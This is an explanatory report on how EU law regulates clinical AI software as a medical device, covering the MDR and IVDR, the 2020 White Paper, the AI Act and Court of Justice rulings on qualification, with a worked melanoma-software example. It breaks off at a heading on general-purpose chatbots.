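# Regulating clinical AI as a medical device: certification, the EU AI Act and the 2020 White Paper

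## How medical device law works and why machine learning strains it

Clinical AI is software, usually built with machine learning, that helps diagnose, predict, monitor or treat disease. In the European Union, much of this software is legally a medical device, like a syringe, a wheelchair or a pacemaker, so its manufacturer must show that it meets many requirements before selling it. Those requirements cover manufactured products of every kind, and most predate the current wave of AI.

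Two EU regulations from 2017 contain the rules. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), known as the MDR, covers medical devices in general. Regulation (EU) 2017/746, the IVDR, covers in vitro diagnostic devices, which test samples from the body such as blood or tissue. The MDR took effect in May 2021 and the IVDR in May 2022, replacing directives from the 1990s. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a pending plan to simplify both laws, the two regulations require more clinical evidence and a more robust check before sale than the directives did. Transitional periods for older devices run until the end of 2027, 2028 or, for some in vitro diagnostics, 2029, so these devices remain on the market beside newer ones.

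### Why software can be a medical device

A program that misreads an electrocardiogram can harm a patient, just as a faulty electrode can, because a doctor may act on the error. Article 2 of the MDR therefore includes software alongside instruments, implants and reagents. Any of these is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it to be used for a medical purpose, such as "diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis, treatment or alleviation of disease". Software need not touch the patient or run on medical equipment, so a program on a remote server can qualify. A company that offers such software to people in the EU, whether as an app or an online diagnostic service, must comply wherever it is based.

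Whether software is a medical device depends on what its manufacturer intends it to do. The risk of harm to patients is not a criterion, according to *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025) from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of national authorities. Software that interprets electrocardiograms is a device because it has a medical purpose, while hospital software for invoicing or staff planning is not. The Finnish medicines agency, Fimea, notes in *Software* that less clear cases almost always need a case-by-case assessment, which the manufacturer makes.

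### From intended purpose to CE marking

A manufacturer starts with the intended purpose, which is the use it states on the label, in the instructions, in promotional material and in its clinical evaluation. Because promotional material counts, a company cannot advertise a use that it disclaims in the manual. Article 7 of the MDR separately bans claims that mislead users about what a device does. Later steps all refer back to the intended purpose. The MDR even defines "performance" as a device's ability to achieve the purpose its manufacturer has stated.

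A device's purpose and inherent risks determine its risk class. Annex VIII of the MDR contains the classification rules, including Rule 11, which covers most medical device software. The class determines how much of the manufacturer's work an outsider checks.

| MDR class | Level of risk | Usual check before sale |
|---|---|---|
| I | Low | The manufacturer declares conformity alone, with narrow exceptions such as sterile products |
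| IIa | Low to medium | A notified body audits the quality system and reviews the file of at least one representative device per category |
| IIb | Medium to high | As for IIa, but with at least one representative device per group of similar devices; for most implants, every device |
| III | High | A notified body audits the quality system and reviews the file of each device |

Under the earlier directives, the European Commission (2012) gave X-ray machines as an example of class IIb and heart valves as an example of class III. The IVDR has its own four classes, A to D, based on separate assessments of the risk to the individual and the risk to public health. Class C tests carry a high individual risk and a moderate public health risk, while both risks are high for class D tests.

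Every manufacturer has to assemble evidence, even for class I devices, whose files no outsider reads before sale. It must run a risk management system and a quality management system, write technical documentation, and carry out a clinical evaluation, which is a continuing assessment of clinical data to show that the device is safe and performs as claimed. The data can come from studies of the device, published work on a demonstrably equivalent device, or experience after sale.

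Conformity assessment is the procedure for checking this material against the law. For classes IIa and above, it requires a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the task. If the result is favourable, the notified body issues a certificate valid for up to five years. For most class I devices, the manufacturer does the whole assessment itself, which is called self-declaration.

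The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for compliance, and affixes the CE marking. The marking is the manufacturer's own statement, though many people take it for an official approval, and the assessment behind it depends on the device's class. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the letters; if there is no number, the manufacturer declared conformity alone. A compliant device with the marking can move freely through the Union, and member states may not block it. The manufacturer must continue to collect and review experience with the device in use, which is called post-market surveillance.

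### Who certifies and who supervises

No European agency approves medical devices the way the Union's authorities approve many medicines. The European Commission noted in 2012 that devices needed only a conformity assessment before sale, not a regulator's authorisation, and the MDR kept that design. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has a limited role. According to EMA's *Medical devices*, the agency gives opinions on certain products that combine a device with a medicine, and it supports the expert panels that notified bodies consult about some high-risk devices. The MDR makes that consultation compulsory for class III implants and for class IIb devices that deliver or remove medicines, but not for software that only reads images.

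The decision to certify therefore rests with the notified bodies, many of them commercial testing companies. Before a member state designates a notified body, national authorities and experts from other countries check its organisation, resources and processes, according to the European Commission's *What a notified body is and what does it do*. In Germany, an office of the federal states called the ZLG designates and monitors these bodies, according to *Notified Bodies*, a page from the federal device regulator, BfArM. The Austrian National Public Health Institute (2026) counted 53 notified bodies under the two regulations.

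A manufacturer may choose any notified body designated for its type of device and pays that body's fees, so the body has a commercial interest in keeping its customers. The MDR requires notified bodies to be free of financial pressure on their judgement. It also bars a manufacturer from applying to two bodies at once and requires it to disclose any application that it withdrew or that another body refused. These rules make it harder to shop for a lenient assessor, but manufacturers still choose and pay the bodies that assess their devices.

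National competent authorities supervise the market. They can demand a manufacturer's documentation, restrict a product, or have it withdrawn or recalled. They also settle disputes between a manufacturer and its notified body over the risk class. Their representatives form the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which a Commission official chairs without a vote. The group seeks consensus and otherwise decides by majority. Its guidance fills many gaps in the regulations, but the MDCG states in its software guidance that the views there are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can give binding interpretations of Union law. The Commission can go further and adopt a legal act that determines whether a given product is a device or which class it belongs to.

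Critics have long wanted more centralised regulation. The French medical journal Prescrire has called since the 2010s for formal marketing authorisations for the highest-risk devices, and in 2026 it argued that EMA should receive the money and legal powers to evaluate them. The European Commission's 2025 proposal instead keeps national responsibility and notified bodies, but adds more coordination. The Commission concedes that practices differ across the Union and that certification times remain hard to predict. This supports the complaint about fragmentation, but it concerns speed and consistency and does not show that a central agency would catch more unsafe devices.

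### How a learned model works

A hypothetical company makes software that estimates, from a photograph of a skin lesion, the chance that the lesion is melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. It offers two versions that use the same model. In the first, dermatologists photograph the lesion through a dermatoscope, a lit magnifier held against the skin, and see the estimate beside the image while they decide whether to remove the lesion for a pathologist to examine. In the second, members of the public photograph a mole with a phone and get the estimate on the screen, with advice to see a doctor if it is above a set level. The company plans to retrain the model as new photographs come in.

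The model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. During training, a program feeds it photographs with known diagnoses (the training data) and gradually adjusts the values to bring the model's estimates closer to those diagnoses. The developers hold back other photographs as test data, because a model can do very well on its training images and poorly on new ones.

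Two figures summarise a test of this kind:

- Sensitivity = melanomas flagged ÷ all melanomas
- Specificity = harmless lesions left unflagged ÷ all harmless lesions

The model produces a probability, so someone has to choose the threshold at which the software flags a mole. A lower threshold catches more melanomas but also flags more harmless moles, so sensitivity rises as specificity falls.

Users can't tell from sensitivity and specificity alone how far to trust a flag. Suppose that software with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% is used by dermatologists on 10,000 suspicious lesions, of which 1,000 are melanomas. It flags 900 of the melanomas and 1,800 of the 9,000 harmless lesions, so one flag in three is right. Now suppose that the public sends in 10,000 photographs containing 50 melanomas, and that the software has the same sensitivity and specificity. It flags 45 of the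 melanomas and 1,990 harmless moles, so about one flag in 45 is right. In practice both figures would probably change too, since phone photographs differ from dermatoscope images.

Performance can also change over time even if no one changes the software. A clinic might buy a new camera or begin to see older patients, so that its images no longer resemble the training data. This is called drift. The software gives no error message, so the clinic will find out only if someone keeps comparing the estimates with the eventual diagnoses.

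### Three strains on device law

Machine learning strains medical device law because a model's behaviour comes from data, its results vary between hospitals and patient groups, and its makers want to update it often.

Device law assumes that a manufacturer can describe its design and make every unit match it. The company behind the melanoma software can document its code, training data and test results, but no engineer wrote the rule that separates melanoma from a harmless mole. If doctors tend to photograph worrying lesions beside a ruler, the model may learn to treat rulers as a sign of cancer, and a reader of the technical file may never notice. Evidence of safety therefore has to come mainly from testing, and the choice of test data matters as much as the design. Errors are also harder to classify under the MDR, which defines an incident chiefly as a malfunction or a deterioration in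 performance. Software with a declared sensitivity of 90% will miss one melanoma in ten even when it performs as declared, so it is unclear whether a single miss counts as an incident.

A certificate covers a device and its intended purpose for the whole Union, but a model's accuracy depends on where people use it. Average accuracy can also hide large differences between groups of patients. For example, a test set might contain 1,000 melanomas, 950 from patients with light skin and 50 from patients with dark skin. If the software finds 874 in the larger group and 26 in the smaller, its sensitivity is 90% overall, but 92% for patients with light skin and 52% for patients with dark skin. The 52% is a rough estimate because it is based on only 50 cases. Article 56 of the MDR lets notified bodies restrict a device's intended purpose to certain groups of patients or require further studies after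 sale, but they can use this power only if the manufacturer's data are detailed enough to show the difference.

A software company can retrain a model every month, but a certificate can last five years and is based on an assessment of a particular version. Retraining may improve average performance and still change the answer for individual patients, including some for whom the old version was right. Leaving the model unchanged also carries risk, because drift continues. A hospital cannot freely adapt the software to its own patients either. Under Article 16 of the MDR, anyone who modifies a marketed device in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's obligations. This rule protects patients from untested changes, but it also discourages local retraining that might correct a poor fit.

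### The AI Act on top of device law

The Union also has a law on AI in all sectors, from recruitment to medicine: the AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* contrasts it with most other attempts to govern the technology, which are ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations. The Act applies in addition to product law. The MDCG's *Interplay between the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) & In vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Regulation* (2025), joint guidance with the Act's own board of national representatives, confirms that one product may fall under both regimes. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes the MDR as the specific law, on clinical safety and performance, and the AI Act as the general one, on matters such as bias and transparency. The Act's main duties attach to high-risk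 AI systems, which Article 6 defines. A system that is high-risk under the Act is not necessarily high-risk under device law, as the recital in DATUREX's *Recital 51* cautions. The duties do not yet apply, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that the law firm Cooley dates to July 2026, postponed them. For AI in regulated products they now start on 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

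## What the 2020 White Paper proposed for health AI and what became law

The AI Act's notion of a high-risk system dates from the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, published on 19 February 2020, more than four years before the Act came into force. A white paper sets out policy options for comment and is not binding. The Commission wanted both to speed up the use of AI and to contain its risks. It considered AI mature enough for large-scale use in health care and promised talks with the sector on faster adoption. It also listed health care first among its examples of sectors where it expected significant risks.

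The Commission proposed new duties only for high-risk applications. All other applications would stay under existing law, with a voluntary label for companies that wanted to commit to more than the law required.

### The two criteria for high risk

An application would generally count as high-risk only if it met both of these criteria:

- It operates in a sector where significant risks are likely. The law would contain a complete list of such sectors, open to periodic review. The Commission's examples were health care, transport, energy and parts of the public sector.
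- Its particular use within that sector is also likely to create significant risks. The Commission suggested judging this by the effects on people, such as a legal effect on someone's rights, a risk of injury, death or significant damage, or an effect that people cannot reasonably avoid.

The Commission included the second criterion because much of the software in a risky sector does little harm when it fails. It wrote that health care may well belong on the list of risky sectors, for example, but that a flaw in a hospital's appointment-scheduling system would not normally be serious enough to justify legislation.

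The melanoma software described earlier would probably have met both criteria when dermatologists use it, since a missed melanoma can kill. The phone version for the public carries the same danger, but the Commission did not explain whether the "healthcare" sector includes an app people use at home without a clinician.

The Commission proposed treating a few uses of AI as high-risk in any sector. It named recruitment, other decisions affecting workers' rights, and remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance in public places by their faces or other bodily features. A hospital that ranked job applicants with AI would therefore have faced the new duties for that system, but not for its scheduling system.

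### Duties, assessment and label

The Commission listed six kinds of requirement for high-risk applications. The right-hand column applies them to the melanoma software.

| Requirement | What the Commission suggested | For the melanoma software |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Data broad enough to cover dangerous situations, and representative enough to avoid unlawful discrimination | Enough photographs of dark skin |
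| Records | A description of the data and how developers selected them, documentation of the training methods and, in justified cases, the data sets themselves | A file showing which clinics supplied the photographs |
| Information | The system's purpose, limits and expected accuracy; notice to people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | Sensitivity and specificity, with the type of camera they hold for |
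| Robustness and accuracy | Reproducible results, sound handling of errors and resistance to attack throughout the system's life | The same estimate each time for the same photograph |
| Human oversight | Human review before or after a result takes effect, live monitoring with the power to stop the system, or limits built into the design | A dermatologist decides whether to remove the lesion |
| Remote biometric identification | Extra safeguards, after a public debate on whether any use is justified | None |

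The 2020 White Paper proposed placing each duty on whoever could best deal with the risk. Developers would have answered for problems that arise in development, and deployers, those who use the system, for some that arise in use. Hospitals would therefore have had duties of their own as deployers, whereas device law places most duties on the manufacturer.

The European Commission also wanted an "objective, prior conformity assessment" of high-risk applications, which could include checks of the algorithm and the training data. It accepted that assessors cannot verify some requirements before sale, such as the duty to inform users. Systems that continue to learn might need repeated assessments. A system that failed because of poor training data might have to be retrained in the EU.

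For applications that were not high-risk, the Commission suggested a voluntary quality label. A company could choose to meet the high-risk requirements, or a similar set written for the label, and then advertise that it had done so. The requirements would bind any company that joined, and authorities would enforce them. Makers of weak products would not have to apply, so the label could at best help buyers identify better ones.

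### What the White Paper said about device law

The Commission proposed no separate regime for medical devices. It wrote that existing sector laws, such as those on medical devices, would continue to govern the matters they already covered, with the new requirements applying in addition. This left it unclear which law would govern a requirement such as accuracy, which both the MDR and the new law would address.

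The White Paper criticised product safety law in general, and some of its criticisms fit medical devices poorly. The European Commission called it an open question whether product safety law covers software sold on its own, but acknowledged in a footnote that the MDR treats such software as a device if it has a medical purpose. The Commission also noted that general safety law covers products but not services, including health services, whereas the MDR already covers online diagnostic services. The criticism about change over time applies more directly to medical devices. The Commission wrote that most safety law concentrates on the risks present when a product goes on sale, while updates and machine learning can create new ones later.

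Another footnote distinguishes AI that informs physicians, AI that informs patients directly and AI that performs medical tasks on a patient. The two versions of the melanoma software fall into the first two groups. The Commission said the three groups raise different safety and liability questions, which it was still examining. Its criteria for high risk did not distinguish between the groups.

In the 2020 White Paper, the Commission proposed that checks on high-risk AI form part of the conformity assessments that already exist for many products. Notified bodies could carry out these checks, and the authorities responsible for medical devices would keep their powers. A manufacturer could therefore expect one assessment with additional content, and a second procedure only if no existing one was suitable.

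### The public consultation

The European Commission extended the deadline for comments from 19 May 2020 to 14 June. According to its final report, *Public consultation on the AI White Paper* (2020), 1,215 people and organisations answered the online survey, 84% of them from the EU, and they sent in more than 400 position papers. Later Commission documents give a total of more than 1,250 contributions, probably because some papers came by email.

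Few respondents were content with the law as it stood. 42% wanted new legislation on AI, 33% thought existing law might have gaps, and only 3% found it fully sufficient. Opinion on the central proposal was more divided:

| Question | In favour | Against or doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Limit new compulsory requirements to high-risk applications | 43% | 31% |
| Create a voluntary label for other applications | 50% | 34% |

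On the first question, most of the remaining respondents chose "other". One chart in the report shows the yes and no figures swapped, but the text gives 43% in favour, and the figures for separate groups fit the text. Among businesses, 55% wanted to limit the duties to high-risk uses, as did 63% of large companies, compared with 39% of citizens. This split matched the groups' interests, since the duties would fall on businesses and protect citizens.

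The European Commission reported that 59% of answers supported defining high risk by the combination of sector and use, but only 449 participants answered that question. About 265 people therefore supported the definition, or 22% of everyone who took part in the consultation. The proposed label also received less support in written comments than in the tick-box question. Some respondents distrusted self-regulation, others feared the cost, and others expected the label to benefit large companies because they could afford it.

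Between 83% and 91% of respondents rated each requirement important or very important, and 62% wanted a combination of checks before and after sale. On the form of assessment, 28% chose external assessment of high-risk applications and 21% chose self-assessment in advance. A risk assessment procedure for products that undergo important changes during their lifetime had 77% support, which matters for software that changes after certification.

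Participants chose to take part, so these percentages do not measure European public opinion. The Commission also broke them down by type of respondent rather than economic sector, so they do not show what doctors, hospitals or patients wanted. The position papers from health organisations are more useful for that.

### Whether two levels suited health care

The argument for a single threshold was mainly about cost. In *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, a brief for the German think tank cep, Gasparotti, Harta and Hoffmann (2020) argued that strict rules for all AI would hurt European start-ups. An American company can grow at home first and meet EU requirements when it enters the EU market, while a European one would pay for compliance from the start. Automating tedious work also saves less money if the law always requires human oversight and a means of redress. Applying the duties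 only to high-risk uses limits both problems. Gasparotti and colleagues also warned that extending the duties to low-risk applications could breach the EU principle of proportionality, which requires that a measure not burden people more than its aim needs.

This is a good argument for sparing a scheduling system the full set of duties, but it does not settle where the threshold should be. In the same brief, Gasparotti and colleagues objected that the Commission's threshold was too vague because it had never defined when a risk is "significant", although the whole test depended on the word. Read literally, the test could cover any use with a legal effect on someone, however trivial, while material damage had to be significant. It was also unclear who would decide whether an application was high-risk. A developer could therefore read the White Paper carefully and still not know whether its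 product was high-risk.

The European Patients' Forum worried that AI uses classed as lower-risk could also harm patients. In *Public consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), it would not endorse limiting the duties to high-risk uses until it knew how the Commission would define those uses in health. It wanted the definition to cover indirect harm as well as wrong diagnoses and treatments. Its examples were unwanted identification of patients from brain scans or genomic data, reduced freedom of choice, social isolation, distress, and "even minimal delays of care" caused by faults in AI systems for hospital management.

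The last example challenges the Commission's scheduling case. A scheduling system that handles 200,000 referrals a year and misplaces one in 2,000 would delay 100 patients. If several of them had a fast-growing cancer, the total harm could exceed that of a diagnostic tool that one clinic uses on a few hundred people. The Forum offered no data on how often such faults occur, so it did not show that scheduling systems are dangerous in practice. Its point still holds, because the harm from a lost appointment depends on what the appointment was for.

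Industry criticised the test from the opposite side, but partly for the same reason. COCIR (2020), the European trade association for medical imaging, radiotherapy and health IT, supported regulation according to risk. But its reply to the White Paper complained that the definition ignored how probable and severe an injury was, how many people it might affect, and how the risk of using an AI system compared with the risk of going without it. That last comparison matters in medicine because an imperfect tool may still catch disease that an overworked clinic would miss. Both organisations wanted a measure of expected harm, which a list of sectors and typical uses cannot provide.

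According to the European Commission, academics and civil society groups often made a more general objection, that the division between high and low risk was too simple. Some civil society groups preferred the German Data Ethics Commission's five-level scheme, which ranges from no regulation for the most harmless systems to a ban on the most dangerous. The White Paper had described this scheme but proposed two levels.

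The MDR already sorted devices into four risk classes. Under the White Paper, an application carried all the new duties or none, although the form of human oversight could vary. The Commission said only that EU laws may categorise risk differently. COCIR asked how the two systems would fit together and proposed that membership of class I, IIa or IIb should not make a device high-risk AI, and that the manufacturer should be able to clarify the device's status. On that reading, only class III devices would have counted automatically, and even class IIb devices would have been excluded unless the manufacturer said otherwise. The proposal would therefore have removed much of the protection along with the duplication.

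MedTech Europe (2020), the trade association for the wider device industry, wanted to keep devices out of the new law. If there had to be a category of high-risk AI, it wanted the law to define it "as narrowly as possible". The association listed existing rules for eight kinds of risk, including safety, privacy, cybersecurity and software changes. Much of this is correct, since the MDR already gives manufacturers duties that address many of these risks, and notified bodies review significant changes.

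MedTech Europe's conclusion went further than this evidence. It wrote that all software with a medical purpose goes through a rigorous certification system before sale, yet most class I devices need only self-declaration. The eight risks did not include discrimination through unrepresentative training data, which the Commission had put under its first requirement. The MDR did not yet apply in 2020, so there was no record of how well it worked for AI. CPME and HOPE (2026), which represent European doctors and hospitals, have since taken the opposite view, writing that the AI Act addresses risks that device law does not explicitly cover.

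### From a list of sectors to product law

In April 2021 the European Commission presented its draft law, the *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021). The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), a staff study, explains the changes from the White Paper and compares five options: a voluntary label alone, separate rules for each sector, a general law with duties for high-risk AI, the same law plus codes of conduct for other AI, and a law with duties for all AI. The Commission chose the fourth, which kept the White Paper's main principle that the heaviest duties apply only above a threshold, but it moved that threshold.

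The Commission dropped the list of sectors because it now thought that broad sectors did little to identify risky uses. It reasoned that a high-risk sector contains harmless applications and a low-risk sector can contain dangerous ones. Its example of a harmless application in a high-risk sector was document management in the courts, similar to the White Paper's example of hospital scheduling. The European Parliament had wanted to keep a list of sectors that included health care, along with a list of risky uses that included medical treatments and procedures.

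Two routes to high-risk status replaced the sector test. An AI system would qualify if it was a product, or a safety component of one, and existing product law required an outside body to assess that product. The European Commission gave AI medical devices as an example of systems that are products in themselves. Other systems would qualify if their use appeared on a list. The Commission set out ten criteria for compiling the list, including the severity of the harm, the number of people affected, whether they can avoid or reverse the result, and how far existing law prevents the harm.

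The criteria partly address COCIR's complaint about probability and severity, but they guide lawmakers in choosing uses for the list and do not measure the risk of an individual product. For devices, the Commission took its threshold from device law, which made it far easier to apply than a test of "significant" risk. An AI system in a device generally counts as high-risk if the device's class requires a notified body. This is nearly the opposite of what COCIR had asked for, since even AI in class IIa devices now counts as high-risk. The Commission acknowledged that "high-risk" could mean different things in the two laws.

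| | White Paper, 2020 | Proposal of 2021 and Act of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Route to high-risk status | A listed sector and a risky use; a few uses in any sector | Outside assessment under product law, or a use on a list |
| Place of health care | One of the listed sectors | No sector list; devices enter through device law and a few other health uses through the list |
| Check before sale | Prior assessment, within existing procedures where possible | Outside assessment for products; mostly the provider's own checks for listed uses |
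| Above high risk | No bans, but a planned debate on biometric identification | Bans on some practices, such as harmful manipulation |
| Below high risk | Existing law and a voluntary label | Existing law, disclosure duties for chatbots and deepfakes, and voluntary codes of conduct |

The AI Act adds risk levels at the top and bottom of the White Paper's two-level design, but it has nothing like the graded middle classes of device law. Its bans on manipulation and social scoring affect few medical products. The duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine matters more for health because it applies to a chatbot whether or not the chatbot is high-risk. The White Paper had listed this duty among the requirements for high-risk systems.

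Codes of conduct replaced the label, and they demand less of the companies that sign up. The European Commission described the label in a 2021 study: national authorities would have checked a system before awarding it the label and monitored the system afterwards. Under the codes, industry would write the commitments and companies would assess their own compliance, with no EU approval. A company that broke its promise might face action for an unfair commercial practice. In the same study, the Commission wrote that non-binding ethical principles cannot build the necessary trust because nobody outside the company can enforce them. That criticism applies with some force to the codes, which companies may decline to adopt.

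Few in the health sector had pushed for the label. MedTech Europe feared confusion with the CE marking, and COCIR thought other forms of communication might work better with trained professionals. The European Patients' Forum expected a label to help patients and professionals find trustworthy products, if users helped design it. The Forum's demand for independent assessment of high-risk health AI before sale had more success, because a notified body assesses AI devices above the lowest class anyway.

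Parliament and the member states adopted the Act in 2024 and kept both routes and the voluntary codes. They added emergency patient triage and health insurance pricing to the list of high-risk uses. They also allowed the provider of a listed system to show that the system poses no "significant risk" of harm. This brought back a phrase that cep had criticised, but with conditions that narrow its meaning.

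Device makers did not get the exclusion they had sought in 2020. According to MedTech Europe's *Medical technology industry perspective on the final AI Act* (2024), many AI products already regulated as devices would be classed as high-risk under the Act, and their manufacturers would have to comply with both the Act and the device regulations. The Commission's 2025 proposal to revise the MDR and IVDR has reopened the question of whether both should apply.

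## Deciding whether the software is a medical device

The duties in the MDR and IVDR, and the AI Act's duties for AI in devices, apply only if a product counts as a medical device. The manufacturer makes this first decision, which regulators call qualification, usually with the help of the guidance document MDCG 2019-11, which the MDCG revised in June 2025. Sobande (2025), in *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)*, found no substantive changes but several clarifications, including one that expressly brings AI into the document's scope.

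### The steps in the guidance

The MDCG has manufacturers work through a series of questions. A "no" to any of the four below keeps a program outside device law.

| Question | Example of "no" | Example of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Is it software, meaning instructions that turn input data into output data? | A treatment guideline saved as a PDF | A program that reads electrocardiograms |
| Does it do more than store, archive, transmit or simply search data? | An archive of X-ray images | A program that marks suspicious areas on X-rays |
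| Does it act for the benefit of individual patients? | A register of infections in a region | A program that estimates one patient's risk of infection |
| Does it have a medical purpose? | An app that plans training for runners | An app that chooses exercises to relieve a patient's joint disease |

After the first question, the MDCG separates out software that only runs another device, such as a laboratory analyser. This software has no medical purpose of its own, but the regulations still cover it as a part or accessory of that device.

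The second question excludes fewer products than one might expect. An image viewer that smooths a picture to make it look better is not regulated as a medical device, but one that sharpens the contrast around a possible tumour to help a doctor notice it may be. Looking up a record by patient number is a simple search, but a tool that interprets ordinary language may go beyond simple search if it contributes to a medical purpose. This could affect many AI products that hospitals buy as search engines.

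The answer to the third question depends on whether the output concerns a particular patient. A medical atlas is not a medical device, and neither is a treatment pathway that is the same for everyone. If a program combines the pathway with one patient's results to recommend a drug, the assessment moves to the last question.

A manufacturer whose software passes all four must then determine which of the two regulations applies. The IVDR applies if the software uses only data from in vitro diagnostics, such as blood tests. If it also uses other data, the manufacturer must decide which source matters most to the result. For example, the MDCG places software that estimates the risk of Down syndrome from blood markers and an ultrasound measurement under the IVDR, because the blood markers are decisive. A hospital score that warns of deterioration from heart rate, breathing and blood pressure falls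 under the MDR, even if users can add laboratory results. The melanoma software analyses photographs of skin on the body, so the MDR applies. Software that detects melanoma in scanned slides of removed tissue would fall under the IVDR.

### Why the stated purpose decides

Whether a product qualifies as a medical device depends on what its manufacturer intends it for, partly because manufacturers have to prove safety and performance for a particular use. No company can test every use that customers might find for a spreadsheet or a camera.

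The leading case on software is *Snitem*, which the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, decided in its *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017*. France had required a national certificate for software that helps doctors prescribe drugs. Philips France and Snitem, an industry association, sued to annul the rule. They argued that some of this software was already a medical device with a CE marking, so France could not add its own requirement. Companies sometimes want their software to count as a medical device, since that status gives them access to the whole EU market.

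The Court of Justice held that software is a medical device only if the manufacturer intends it for a specifically medical purpose, and that use in a medical setting is not enough. Software that checks a patient's data for drug interactions, contraindications and excessive doses has such a purpose, even though it never acts on the body. Software has no such purpose if it only stores records, names the generic version of a drug, or displays the contraindications from the drug's instructions. The case arose under the directive that preceded the MDR, but the Court still applies its reasoning.

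Since promotional material counts towards the intended purpose, authorities also read a product's website and app-store page. *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* (Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert, 2025) examines an app that made medical claims despite a disclaimer. The app, Health Tracker: BP Monitor, came from a company in Hong Kong. It had an estimated 5 million downloads by June 2024 and ranked among the most popular free health apps in the five largest EU countries. Its "AI Doctor" chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Users described their symptoms to one of five characters, each labelled as an expert in a medical field, and the chatbot suggested diagnoses and sometimes a treatment plan.

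When users first opened the app, it displayed a notice that it was no substitute for professional medical advice. Freyer and colleagues still concluded that it was a medical device, because of its claimed medical purpose. Their conclusion is not a ruling by an authority, but it fits the legal definition well. In November 2024 they searched app stores and the web and listed 16 health products built on language models, none of which had approval as a medical device in the EU or the United States. Some, such as a tool for clinical documentation, may not have needed approval.

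### The wristband judgment of 2026

On 2 July 2026 the Court of Justice added a second condition alongside the stated purpose, in a case about plastic wristbands. According to Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026), the German company Diagramm Halbach had sold blank identification wristbands to a nursing service without checking for a CE marking. The manufacturer advertised that the bands helped staff give the right drug to the right patient, and cited statistics on medical errors. A German trade association that fights unfair competition sued the seller, arguing that the bands were medical devices.

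The Court disagreed. Only statements about how people are to use a product help determine its purpose, and the advertising described the bands only as a way to identify patients. The error statistics were background to the sales pitch. The product must also be objectively capable of a medical function, and a blank wristband can do no more than a name badge.

The referring German court noted that some makers of wristbands apparently put a CE marking on them only for marketing. Heuking's *Patient Wristbands as Medical Devices or Mere Identification Tools* (2026) warns that this may mislead customers and so break competition law. A maker can therefore err by treating an ordinary product as a medical device, as well as by failing to recognise that a product is one. The wristband case also shows that a competitor or trade association can bring such a dispute before an ordinary court without a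 regulator acting first.

The Court required both a medical purpose and a medical function, so a product with the function but no stated medical purpose would still fail the first condition. The judgment therefore gives less clear support to a further conclusion that lawyers have drawn. Bird & Bird's *Is Your Healthcare AI Tool a Medical Device* advises that companies cannot escape the MDR by calling a product administrative if it objectively supports diagnosis or treatment, and Heuking likewise reads the function test as a bar to evasion. The wristbands had neither a medical purpose nor a medical function, so the Court did not have to decide such a case.

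The lawyers' advice is sound for a company whose own description of its product reveals a medical purpose. A company that writes in its manual that a tool ranks possible diagnoses has stated a medical use, even if its brochure calls the tool something else. The advice is less certain for a company that consistently describes its product as general-purpose. The test of function presumably also concerns the kind of task a product performs, not how well it performs it, since otherwise a diagnostic app that didn't work could fall outside the law.

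### Similar products on either side of the line

One smartwatch app can be a medical device while another is not, even if both use the same sensors to record movement and blood oxygen overnight and share most of their code. An app that displays hours slept and a sleep-quality score is not a device if its maker offers it for general well-being and mentions no disease. An app that warns users when it finds the drops in oxygen typical of sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, is a device because it detects a disease, much like the MDCG's example of a watch app that alerts users to irregular heartbeats. If the first app's maker wrote on its app-store page that the score could reveal apnoea, it would be claiming a medical purpose, and under Article 7 of the MDR it would need clinical evidence for the claim.

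Tools that listen to a consultation and write the notes are harder to classify. Sidley's *Is my product a medical device* suggests that software which transcribes the conversation, structures the notes or drafts a referral letter may count as administrative, depending on what it does and the claims made for it. It is more likely to be a device if it ranks possible diagnoses, calculates a risk or suggests a dose. For example, if a patient mentions chest pain on climbing stairs, a tool that adds "consider angina" to the notes is contributing to a diagnosis as well as keeping a record.

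Tools that summarise fall between these two. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology*, a review from April 2026 that includes a legal assessment, concludes that AI has a medical purpose when it independently writes medical reports from patient data and those reports become the basis for further treatment. Heuking, by contrast, places documentation tools outside the MDR as long as they offer no decision support. A language model that condenses 40 pages of records into one selects which information to leave out, and a doctor may rely on that selection. The stricter view is therefore somewhat persuasive for summaries, but much less so for plain transcripts.

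Both versions of the melanoma software are devices. Each estimates the chance of a disease from one person's photograph, and the MDCG treats software for professionals and laypeople alike. The phone version's advice to see a doctor does not change this, because the user still receives information about a possible cancer. An app that only stored dated photographs of moles side by side would not be a device. It would probably become one if its maker added a feature that flagged suspicious changes, so manufacturers have to repeat the assessment whenever they add functions.

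### Modules and electronic health records

Hospital software often combines dozens of functions, and only some of them are medical. In *Snitem*, the Court of Justice ruled that only the modules that meet the definition of a medical device need a CE marking. A module that detects abnormalities on scans or suggests a lower dose for a patient with kidney disease is a device, even if it is part of an electronic health record that replaces paper files and is not itself a device.

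The manufacturer has to set the boundary between the medical modules and the rest of the software, and tell users which parts carry the CE marking. According to the MDCG, non-medical functions belong in the assessment if the medical module needs them to work. For example, a drug-interaction checker might display its warnings on the screen of an ordinary record system. The record system is still not a device, but the maker of the checker must test whether doctors notice the warnings there.

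### General-purpose chatbots

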